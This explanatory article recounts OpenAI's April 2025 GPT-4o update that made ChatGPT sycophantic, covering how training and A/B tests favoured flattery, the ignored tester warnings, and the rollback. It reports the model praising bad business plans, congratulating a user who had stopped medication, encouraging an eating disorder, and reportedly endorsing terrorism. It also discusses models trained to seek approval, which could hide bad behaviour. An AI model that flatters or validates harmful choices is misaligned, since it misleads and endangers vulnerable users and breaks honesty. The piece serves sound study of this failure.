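# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy update and its rollback

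## ChatGPT's default model and the problem of flattery before April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, its chatbot, that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's system prompt (the instructions it receives before each conversation) late on 27 April, and the next day began a roughly 24-hour rollback to an earlier version. Researchers had written about this fault, which they call sycophancy, since 2021, and OpenAI had published a rule against it ten weeks before the release.

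### GPT-4o and its updates

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni" because the model accepts any combination of text, audio, image and video, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). OpenAI also promised the model to free users, which mattered more for the events of 2025 than its range of inputs. *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* described it as having the intelligence of the earlier GPT-4 at a much higher speed. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model. By 29 April 2025, when OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Some of them had begun to ask it deeply personal questions. OpenAI wrote that it had not seen this use as much even a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus.

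The name GPT-4o covered a series of models. OpenAI said it had released five major updates "focused on changes to personality and helpfulness" since the launch. It did not specify which five, but the number fits the general GPT-4o updates listed in its *Model Release Notes* before April 2025.

| Date | What OpenAI told users about the update |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | Users "tend to prefer" it; no account of how the answers differ |
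| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files, and better updating of memory from conversations |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing, better suited to its audience |
| 29 January 2025 | Newer training data, better reading of images, more emojis |
| 27 March 2025 | "More intuitive, creative, and collaborative", better at following instructions, fewer emojis |

In the August entry, OpenAI said experiments and user feedback showed that people preferred the new version, but admitted that it could not yet say exactly how the answers had changed. So eight months before the April update, OpenAI was already treating user preference as a reason to release a model whose behaviour it could not fully describe. Outsiders knew even less. Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, complained on 27 March that the release notes for what looked like a significant upgrade amounted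 to a single tweet. He also warned software developers that the label OpenAI used to sell access to ChatGPT's current model tended to switch to a different model without notice.

Complaints about flattery started before the April release. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, links them to the March update and describes Reddit threads, with thousands of upvotes, about a chatbot that was relentlessly chipper and did not push back on even the worst ideas. For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that in March the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked several lieutenants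 to look into it. The March update came out only a few days before the end of the month, so some of those emails may well concern the January version. OpenAI called the March version GG internally and restored it at the end of April.

### How post-training makes an assistant

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model can continue a paragraph, but it does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and OpenAI did new post-training for every GPT-4o update.

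Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and the training program rates each one. The program then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeats the cycle with further prompts.

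The rating comes from reward signals, which are scores for different qualities of an answer. OpenAI says its signals are meant to measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules, and whether users like them. Such scores often come from a preference model, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes. Crowd-workers compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The preference model learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and its prediction serves as the score.

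With several signals in play, the developer has to decide how much each one counts. In the simplest scheme the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is one signal's score for the answer and each w is that signal's weight. OpenAI has not published its signals or weights, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering, vaguer one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the blunt answer totals 0.80 and the flattering one 0.58, so training favours bluntness. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the totals become 0.60 and 0.74, and training favours flattery, although neither answer has changed and accuracy still counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to a mix of this general kind.

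### The forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user with praise, agreement or validation at the expense of what is true or good for them. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the word to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and point out that its historical sense assumes a human flatterer seeking personal gain. A language model can produce the same pattern without that motive if pleasing answers earned high scores in training.

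The easiest form to recognise is agreement with a false claim. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologises and names India when the user doubts the answer. In unearned praise, the model rates a weak poem or a poor business plan more highly because the user wrote it or likes it. In validation, the model encourages a user's anger, suspicion or rash plans. OpenAI used the word sycophancy in this wide sense when it wrote that the April update had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" as well as flattering people.

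Some of these forms are easier for developers to test for than others. They can detect agreement with false claims by using an answer key. To test for praise, they can ask for feedback on the same text twice, once with a hint that the user wrote it, and compare the responses. Neither method works well for validation, since there may be no correct reply to someone who is furious with their family. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) addresses this gap with a questionnaire-style measure for human and automated raters. People's ratings of "excitement", one of the scale's components, were associated with a positive view of the model, while ratings of "obsequiousness" were not. This result bears directly on training from user feedback, because people enjoy some of what makes an answer sycophantic.

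Researchers have not agreed on which of these behaviours to measure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that variously count agreement with factual errors, endorsement of a user's conduct in personal conflicts, or support for a user's political views. *Alignment Without Understanding* (September 2025) found that existing classifications overlooked the emotional side. Some evidence also suggests that the behaviours are separate inside the models. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier could tell the modes apart only 57.8% of the time from the text of the answers alone, but the models' internal activity separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. These modes need not coincide with the three forms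 above, but the result is still a reason for caution, because a model that passes a test for false agreement may fail badly on praise or validation.

### Warnings and experiments, 2021 to 2023

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, described "sycophant models" that "single-mindedly pursue human approval" in a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. She compared people who train a powerful model to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in a trial, where both an honest manager and a sycophant who does whatever makes the child happy in the short term may do well. Similarly, people training a model reward what looks good to them and cannot always tell whether it is good. Her examples include a financial adviser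 model that steers customers into Ponzi schemes because the apparent returns win praise.

Cotra also considered what happens when people discover the bad behaviour later and penalise it. The model might become honest or learn to hide the behaviour better, and she thought it very unclear which. She reported that her colleagues disagreed too. Optimists expected plenty of chances to practise on milder problems and fix them as they arose, while pessimists expected few chances to practise on the hardest ones, such as deliberate deception. She was arguing by analogy about systems far more capable than any that existed in 2021. The more modest point that applies to GPT-4o is that training a model to win people's approval also rewards it for whatever they approve of by mistake, whether or not the model has goals.

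In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models tailor their answers to a user's views. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which a user first introduces themselves as holding some view, for instance on politics or philosophy, and checked whether the model's choice matched it. Larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. The set-up was artificial, as Sharma and colleagues noted a year later, because the users stated their views outright, and nobody yet knew whether commercial products would behave the same way in ordinary use.

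Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 2 from Meta. They asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, with and without a line such as "I really like" or "I wrote". Comments were warmer when the user claimed to like or have written the text, and harsher when the user claimed to dislike it. In a second task, the researchers responded to the assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, though they could name the right poet when asked.

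The second half of the paper looks for the cause in human preferences. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful one, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or agreed more with the user. They then fitted a statistical model of the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

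Each φ is +1, 0 or −1 depending on how the two answers compare on that feature, each α measures how strongly that feature affects people's choices, and the function σ turns the sum into a probability. This simple model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Its effect was mild, since a single feature changed the probability by about 6% at most, and people also favored truthful answers.

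In another experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, wrote a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistaken user. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored this answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

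These figures warrant caution because the flattering answers were unusually convincing, each being the best of 4,096 attempts, and the crowd-workers could not look anything up. The crowd-workers also did not hold the mistaken belief themselves. In ChatGPT, the person giving the thumbs-up is the one the model has just agreed with, which is some reason to expect a stronger pull toward agreement there, though the experiment did not measure it.

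Human preferences do not fully explain sycophancy. Some forms grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the behaviour was present before that stage began. When Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of several answers, two forms became rarer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 openly available models at successive stages of training. It found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained model. This traces at least this behaviour to post-training, the stage OpenAI was repeating with every update. By early 2025 anyone could test for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists Anthropic's question set and the one from Sharma and colleagues among the public benchmarks.

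### OpenAI's rule against sycophancy

OpenAI had also published its position on sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The company introduced the document in May 2024 and substantially revised it on 12 February 2025, as it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A section of the revised *Model Spec* (2025), headed "Don't be sycophantic", tells the assistant to avoid sycophancy because it "erodes trust". On objective questions, the assistant should give the same facts however the user phrases the question, and should not change its stance solely to agree. On subjective ones, such as a request for criticism, it should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

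OpenAI's examples show how strict it meant the rule to be. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about a hotel room and a McDonald's meal. OpenAI marks a reply calling the poem vivid and evocative as a violation because it fails to mention that the poem does not follow the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The rule deals mostly with facts and with feedback on ideas and work. The nearest example about emotional reassurance is in the neighbouring section on honesty, which permits small white lies in conversation. In that example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and OpenAI treats the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as going beyond a permitted white lie.

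The Decoder, an AI news site, interpreted the February rule as a response to criticism that OpenAI's models were too agreeable, and left open whether the company's next models would follow it. OpenAI published another version of the Model Spec on 11 April, two weeks before the GPT-4o update. The company's required pre-release checks for new models still did not include a test for sycophancy.

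## How the update was tested and approved

OpenAI called its regular revisions of the models in ChatGPT "mainline updates". It explained on 2 May 2025 that engineers often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in a single model for review. The changes in the April update included better use of user feedback, fresher data and improvements to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to sycophancy once engineers combined them. If so, only tests of the combined model could have revealed the problem.

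### From many candidates to one

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes, hoping to improve its science, its coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. They kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety and ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets a new model and the company compares their behaviour with that of other users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one candidate, which OpenAI staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither the reporters' article nor OpenAI's explanations give the size of these effects, the number of users or the length of the trial.

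Picking a winner this way can itself favour flattery. If five candidates are equally capable but differ in how much they flatter, and users enjoy flattery, the most flattering one will tend to win, even if the engineers never meant any of them to flatter. Selection by preference does not always favour flattery, as Sharma and colleagues' experiment with a preference model showed, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how strong the effect was in April. Still, HH won on measures that flattery could easily raise.

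By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 to help develop products that would make money. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told the New York Times that this was controversial, because OpenAI had until then cared about whether a demonstration impressed people, and some colleagues did not see why usage should matter. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that staff credited the model with helping to produce big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to To Vima's reprint of the report, *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*.

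Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable to infer about someone who uses ChatGPT to write code, but people can also return for company or praise. In autumn 2024, OpenAI safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month of daily use. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, a rise in use does not show that users are better off.

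### What each review could detect

OpenAI sorted its checks on a finished candidate model into four groups. Only some of the safety tests were launch-blocking, meaning a failure would stop the release.

| Review | What it measured | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Engineers dropped weaker candidates, but OpenAI mentions no formal pass mark |
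| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in use | No |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes, though OpenAI used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage | OpenAI mentions no formal rule, but good results decided the April launch |

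The first item in OpenAI's list is offline evaluations, which the company used as a proxy for how useful a model would be to its users. The April candidate's results "generally looked good", including on evaluations of behaviour and personality. OpenAI later concluded that the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. It has not published the prompts, but the evaluations could have missed the problem because mathematics and coding tests rarely include a user who is attached to a bad plan, and a grader looking for a pleasant personality may well give a gushing reply a high mark.

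No test in the release process tracked sycophancy specifically, even though the Model Spec forbade it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models mirroring users and users relying on models emotionally, but had not made this work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff were already developing sycophancy tests. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests". He thought OpenAI should definitely have tested for sycophancy, but asked what the tests would have shown if it had.

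Whether an existing sycophancy test would have caught the problem depends on the test. A model could do well on Anthropic's multiple-choice questions from 2022 while praising every business plan it received. The tests in which Sharma and colleagues hinted that the user had written a text come closer to what went wrong in April. Even with those tests, OpenAI would have had to decide how much extra warmth was too much. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, took questions on Reddit a few hours after the rollback. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), she said the company was still building finer and more objective measures of sycophancy, and pointed out that not all compliments are equal.

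OpenAI's second kind of review was expert testing, which staff called "vibe checks". Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well talked at length with each new model and judged whether its answers felt helpful, respectful and in line with the company's stated values. OpenAI wanted them to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. In April, something seemed off to the testers, but they had only an impression to report, while the other reviews had numbers, and no rule required anyone to act on it.

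Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, thought that human experts may well pick up subtle shifts in behaviour better than benchmarks or crowd ratings do. But she doubted that their judgments of a model's personality would be stable, or would help much in assessing how risky an update was. She expected people's sense of what is appropriate to differ from one person to the next and to change as they learn what the models can do. On this view, some of the noise in the tests arises because nobody has defined well what a good personality is.

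The safety evaluations could have blocked the release, but OpenAI had designed them mostly to check whether the model refused to help users do something harmful. A sycophantic model can also harm well-meaning users by agreeing with them. OpenAI did test answers to questions about suicide and health, which is closer to this risk, but a model may answer a direct question about medication correctly and still praise a user's reckless decision.

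OpenAI reserved some of its heavier safety checks for bigger releases. It tested for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier of capability. It used red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, on those models and on risky new kinds of product. The company expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", and it has not said whether it ran either check on it. Both look for dangers other than sycophancy, so running them would probably not have changed the result.

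According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI was loosening its safety practices around the time of the release. On 10 April the Financial Times reported that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. On 15 April OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before release under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe dangers. These changes make weak testing more plausible, but they do not show that the April update was tested less than earlier ones. The gap in the blocking tests also seems to predate April. OpenAI said its review of general behaviour was less robust and less formal than that of recognised safety risks, and did not present this as a recent change.

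Hullman found it naive to treat personality as separate from safety when people had already discussed at length how language models can persuade users of false things. She thought it odd that OpenAI saw these behavioural risks as less pressing than cyberattacks or biological weapons. She acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, since the effects of a change of tone are harder to predict than those of a model giving out specific dangerous information. That difficulty explains why OpenAI might have underestimated the harm, but it is less of an excuse for having no test for sycophancy, which the company had already identified as something its models should avoid.

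### Why more A/B data would not have helped

OpenAI ran its A/B tests with a small number of users and looked at aggregate figures. One might suppose that the sample was too small to reveal the problem. A calculation with invented numbers shows why a larger sample would not have solved it. Suppose OpenAI collects 100,000 ratings of the old model and 100,000 of the new one, and the share of thumbs-up clicks rises from 60% to 62%. If the ratings are independent of one another, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move it, is:

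SE = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100,000 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022

The standard error is 0.22 percentage points. The rise of 2 points is about nine times as large, so chance is not a credible explanation. With a million ratings in each group, the same rise would be about 29 standard errors. The extra ratings would make OpenAI more certain that people liked the new model better, but would give it no more information about whether the model was candid with them.

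The 2 points might come from more accurate answers, or from a model that has become a little worse at most tasks and much more flattering in personal conversations. If personal conversations supply a fifth of the ratings and approval there rises from 60% to 75%, approval of everything else can fall to 58.75% and the total will still be 62%. Changes in rare cases are even harder to see in an average. If one rating in a thousand comes from a person in a crisis, all of those people could switch from disliking the answers to liking them and the total would rise by only 0.1 points, which would count in favour of the launch.

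OpenAI would have had to measure candour to learn whether the update changed it. For example, reviewers could have read 1,000 answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them. If they had found unearned praise in 20% of the old model's answers and 35% of the new one's, the difference would have been more than seven standard errors, from a hundredth of the data. The reviewers would have had to agree on what counts as unearned, so Hullman's doubt about how stable such judgments are would apply here too, but they would at least have been judging candour itself.

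A longer trial might have helped, though a larger one would not have. People click thumbs-up moments after reading an answer, but they may take weeks to regret following bad advice. In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. In a longer trial, users who tired of constant praise might have rated the model lower. But others might have grown more attached to it, and their return visits would have improved the results further.

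The A/B tests also relied partly on the same kinds of user feedback as the training. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal for the April update, then counted the same kind of click when it tested the result. Its side-by-side comparisons had a similar weakness, because a model trained to win such comparisons is likely to win them in a test too. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, as excerpted by ziyunli, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

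The Journal reported that OpenAI had seen little improvement on internal evaluations of science or reasoning in prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals. This is another reason to doubt that a model's popularity with users shows how capable it is. The finding concerns GPT-4o's development in general, and HH had to score well on intelligence to reach the A/B tests. Some staff had also warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe.

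### Two accounts of the experts' warning

OpenAI disclosed on 2 May that people inside the company had had doubts about the update, which its shorter explanation of 29 April had not mentioned. Employees described these doubts more sharply to the Times in November 2025.

| | OpenAI, 2 May 2025 | Employees, as reported by the Times |
|---|---|---|
| Who had doubts | "Some expert testers" | The Model Behavior team, according to one of its members |
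| What they noticed | A change in tone and style; the model "felt" slightly off | HH felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language |
| Whether they called it sycophancy | Not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing, although staff had discussed the risk "for a while" | The team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees |
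| Why OpenAI launched anyway | Positive signals from users who had tried the model | Performance metrics won out over the vibe check |

The two accounts agree that people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour thought something was wrong with it, and that OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it. The accounts may also be compatible on sycophancy. OpenAI denied only that testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy as part of hands-on testing. A team could have discussed it in a workplace group chat on Slack while mentioning only tone and style in its formal feedback. The two labels also overlap, because over-the-top validation is a matter of tone and is sycophancy in the wide sense OpenAI used in the same post. If this reading is correct, OpenAI's statement was accurate but understated what its staff had noticed, compared with the employees' account.

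"Slightly off" is a milder judgment than the one in the Times, and outsiders cannot tell which is closer to what the testers said in April. It is also unclear whether the people who approved the launch had read the Slack channel or heard anyone use the word sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel between the vibe check and the decision, but do not give a date for it. They do not report that the team asked OpenAI to hold the update back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises their article, says the team "warned against the release", which goes further than the original, where the team says HH felt off.

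The accounts may also differ on the order of events. In the Times's account, the vibe check came after HH had won the A/B tests. OpenAI lists expert testing before A/B tests but says only that it happens before launch, so testers may have tried the model at several points. If the Times is right about the order, the testers were criticising a model that colleagues already knew users preferred, which would have made their objection harder to press.

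OpenAI and the employees both had reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI wrote its account within days, with its records at hand, but it was defending its reputation. The employees spoke months later, after the outcome of the release was known and when the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Some of them spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. However, three people described the Slack channel, and OpenAI's admission that testers had doubts supports the rest of what they said. Staff were therefore probably discussing sycophancy by name before the launch, but the evidence that the decision-makers knew this is much weaker.

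OpenAI's internal records, including messages from the Slack channel, could show what the testers had noticed and who had read about it. In July 2025 Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what the company's messages showed about its knowledge of sycophancy. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 a bipartisan coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on subjects including model sycophancy and user retention.

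### The decision to launch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though the evaluations and A/B results were positive. It launched the update, and a week later called this "the wrong call". Neither OpenAI nor the Times has identified who gave the final approval. Turley oversaw the update, but that doesn't show that he alone made the decision.

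Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers' vibe checks. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further and proposed giving those testers a veto. He compared their unease to Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there. Under his proposal, if testers felt that something was wrong, OpenAI would have to find out what it was, and could still launch only after persuading them. He was stunned that bad qualitative feedback had not already been a reason to block a launch, which OpenAI promised to change after the rollback.

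The case against a veto is that testers may object to a change that is harmless or that most users would welcome. Jang said that some people had appreciated the April version's outgoing, emoji-rich personality. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had objected to earlier updates that turned out well. If they objected to most of them, ignoring them in April was a more understandable mistake than it seems.

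But if the Times is right, the testers' complaint was specific enough for OpenAI to check before deciding how much to trust it. Staff could have written a few dozen prompts in which users described bad plans or angry suspicions, and compared HH's replies with those of the model already in ChatGPT. Waiting a few days for the results would have done little harm, because users already had a working version of GPT-4o.

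John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that OpenAI had given too little detail for outsiders to tell a blunder in deployment from a "five alarm fire". Mowshowitz agreed that much about the training remained unknown, but thought OpenAI had said enough about the decision to release the update. In his view, the company had no test for one of the most likely failures and had disregarded the experts who noticed it. Mowshowitz is more convincing about the decision, since both of his points rest on OpenAI's own admissions. OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday 24 April. It did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

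## Release, complaints and rollback, 24 to 29 April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out HH to ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April, and Altman posted on X that day that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". In its release notes, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better timing in saving memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive. OpenAI did not mention a warmer tone or more praise in the notes.

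Four days later, OpenAI had withdrawn the update from all users. The sequence below follows OpenAI's account of 2 May, with details from Hill and Valentino-DeVries and from posts by OpenAI staff.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts sending HH to users |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete; Altman posts about it on X |
| Saturday 26 April | Complaints spread on X and Reddit; by now Altman has admitted that the model flatters too much |
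| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and, late at night, changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users get the earlier version first, then paying users; OpenAI publishes its first explanation |

### The first complaints

OpenAI wrote that it spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that by Sunday, 27 April, the model was clearly not behaving as expected. Altman had already admitted in a reply that the model "glazes too much", slang for lavishing praise on someone, according to the original version of The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), dated 26 April. Know Your Meme's entry *GPT-4o Glazing Users* quotes the rest of his reply, "will fix".

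The head of the company knew about the flattery at least a day before OpenAI acted. OpenAI has not said what it learned between Saturday and Sunday, or how much of it came from its own data rather than from screenshots on social media. The usage figures and thumbs-up clicks that had favoured HH in the A/B test may well have stayed favourable over the weekend. If so, public complaints revealed a problem that the company's measurements could not.

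Complaints came from ordinary users as well as AI enthusiasts. On 28 April VentureBeat (2025) collected warnings from Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023, and Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face. It also quoted an X user whose non-technical sister had started to find ChatGPT hard to trust. A Reddit user wrote about a friend who was asking ChatGPT for help with a relationship. The user said it had been fairly good at this before, but now told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. Both stories are second-hand, but they describe ordinary use, unlike most of the famous screenshots.

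### What HH told people

Many of the best-known examples were jokes or deliberate tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post about a plan to sell "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan genius and, according to the post's title, urged the user to put $30,000 into it. Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English. ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145, above at least 98% of people. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes another test, in which a user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT reassured the user that this was not wrong.

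Some users tested ChatGPT on more dangerous subjects. AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticises AI companies, posted ChatGPT's reply to a message written as if by someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because of a delusion. The reply congratulated the writer and expressed pride in them. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and got encouragement for it. A third user shared a long exchange that they said ended with ChatGPT endorsing terrorism.

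It is less clear whether other users meant what they wrote. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, describes a screenshot in which a person said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet" and received enthusiastic support, but does not say whether the person was serious. It is also unclear whether the user was serious in a Reddit screenshot in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, in which ChatGPT appeared to be proud of them for coming off their medication.

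Some staged examples are stronger evidence than others. Someone who proposes a soggy cereal cafe may be inviting the model to play along, as a friend might. But the model had no way of knowing that the writer of the message about medication was pretending, and a person in a real crisis could have sent the same words. That test is nearly as good as a real case for showing that HH could respond dangerously. None of the screenshots shows how often such replies occurred. People post the most striking answers they get, the same message can produce different answers, and a screenshot may leave out earlier messages or saved memories that influenced the reply.

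The milder examples are probably closer to what most people saw. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, recalled asking for feedback on an outline and being told that her material was "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. The writer Tim Urban pasted in some chapters of a manuscript and joked that he now felt like Mark Twain. When one user complained that ChatGPT had become too sycophantic, it praised the user's unusual self-awareness.

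OpenAI's two explanations, its release notes and the Times's investigation do not include a count of HH's users. The nearest figure is OpenAI's total of 500 million weekly users. HH was the default model for about three days before the rollback began, so hundreds of millions of people may have received at least one reply from it. But users could pick other models, and many weekly users do not open ChatGPT on any given weekend. Those who used HH only for a task such as writing a spreadsheet formula may have seen no flattery. Some people may also have encountered HH in other companies' products, since The Decoder reported that one label developers use to access OpenAI's models still pointed to the newest ChatGPT version.

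### Who noticed, and who liked it

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people recognise and respond to sycophancy. They searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025. These were all written at least two months after the rollback, so they cannot show how people reacted to HH itself. However, the users detected sycophancy in much the same ways as people had in April.

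Some users noticed stock phrases of praise at the start of every answer. Others tested ChatGPT with material they knew to be bad, as Whiton had done with his spelling. One startup founder deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported every one. Users also asked another chatbot the same question, or reworded it to see whether the answer changed to suit them.

All of these methods except spotting stock phrases require something to compare the answer with. A person who believes in a bad plan and discusses it with only one chatbot has no such comparison, and is probably less likely to notice the flattery than someone testing for it. Memory is an unreliable substitute for a comparison. One user in the study recalled the April 2025 release of GPT-4o as objective and thought the flattery began after May, which is hard to reconcile with the complaints in April.

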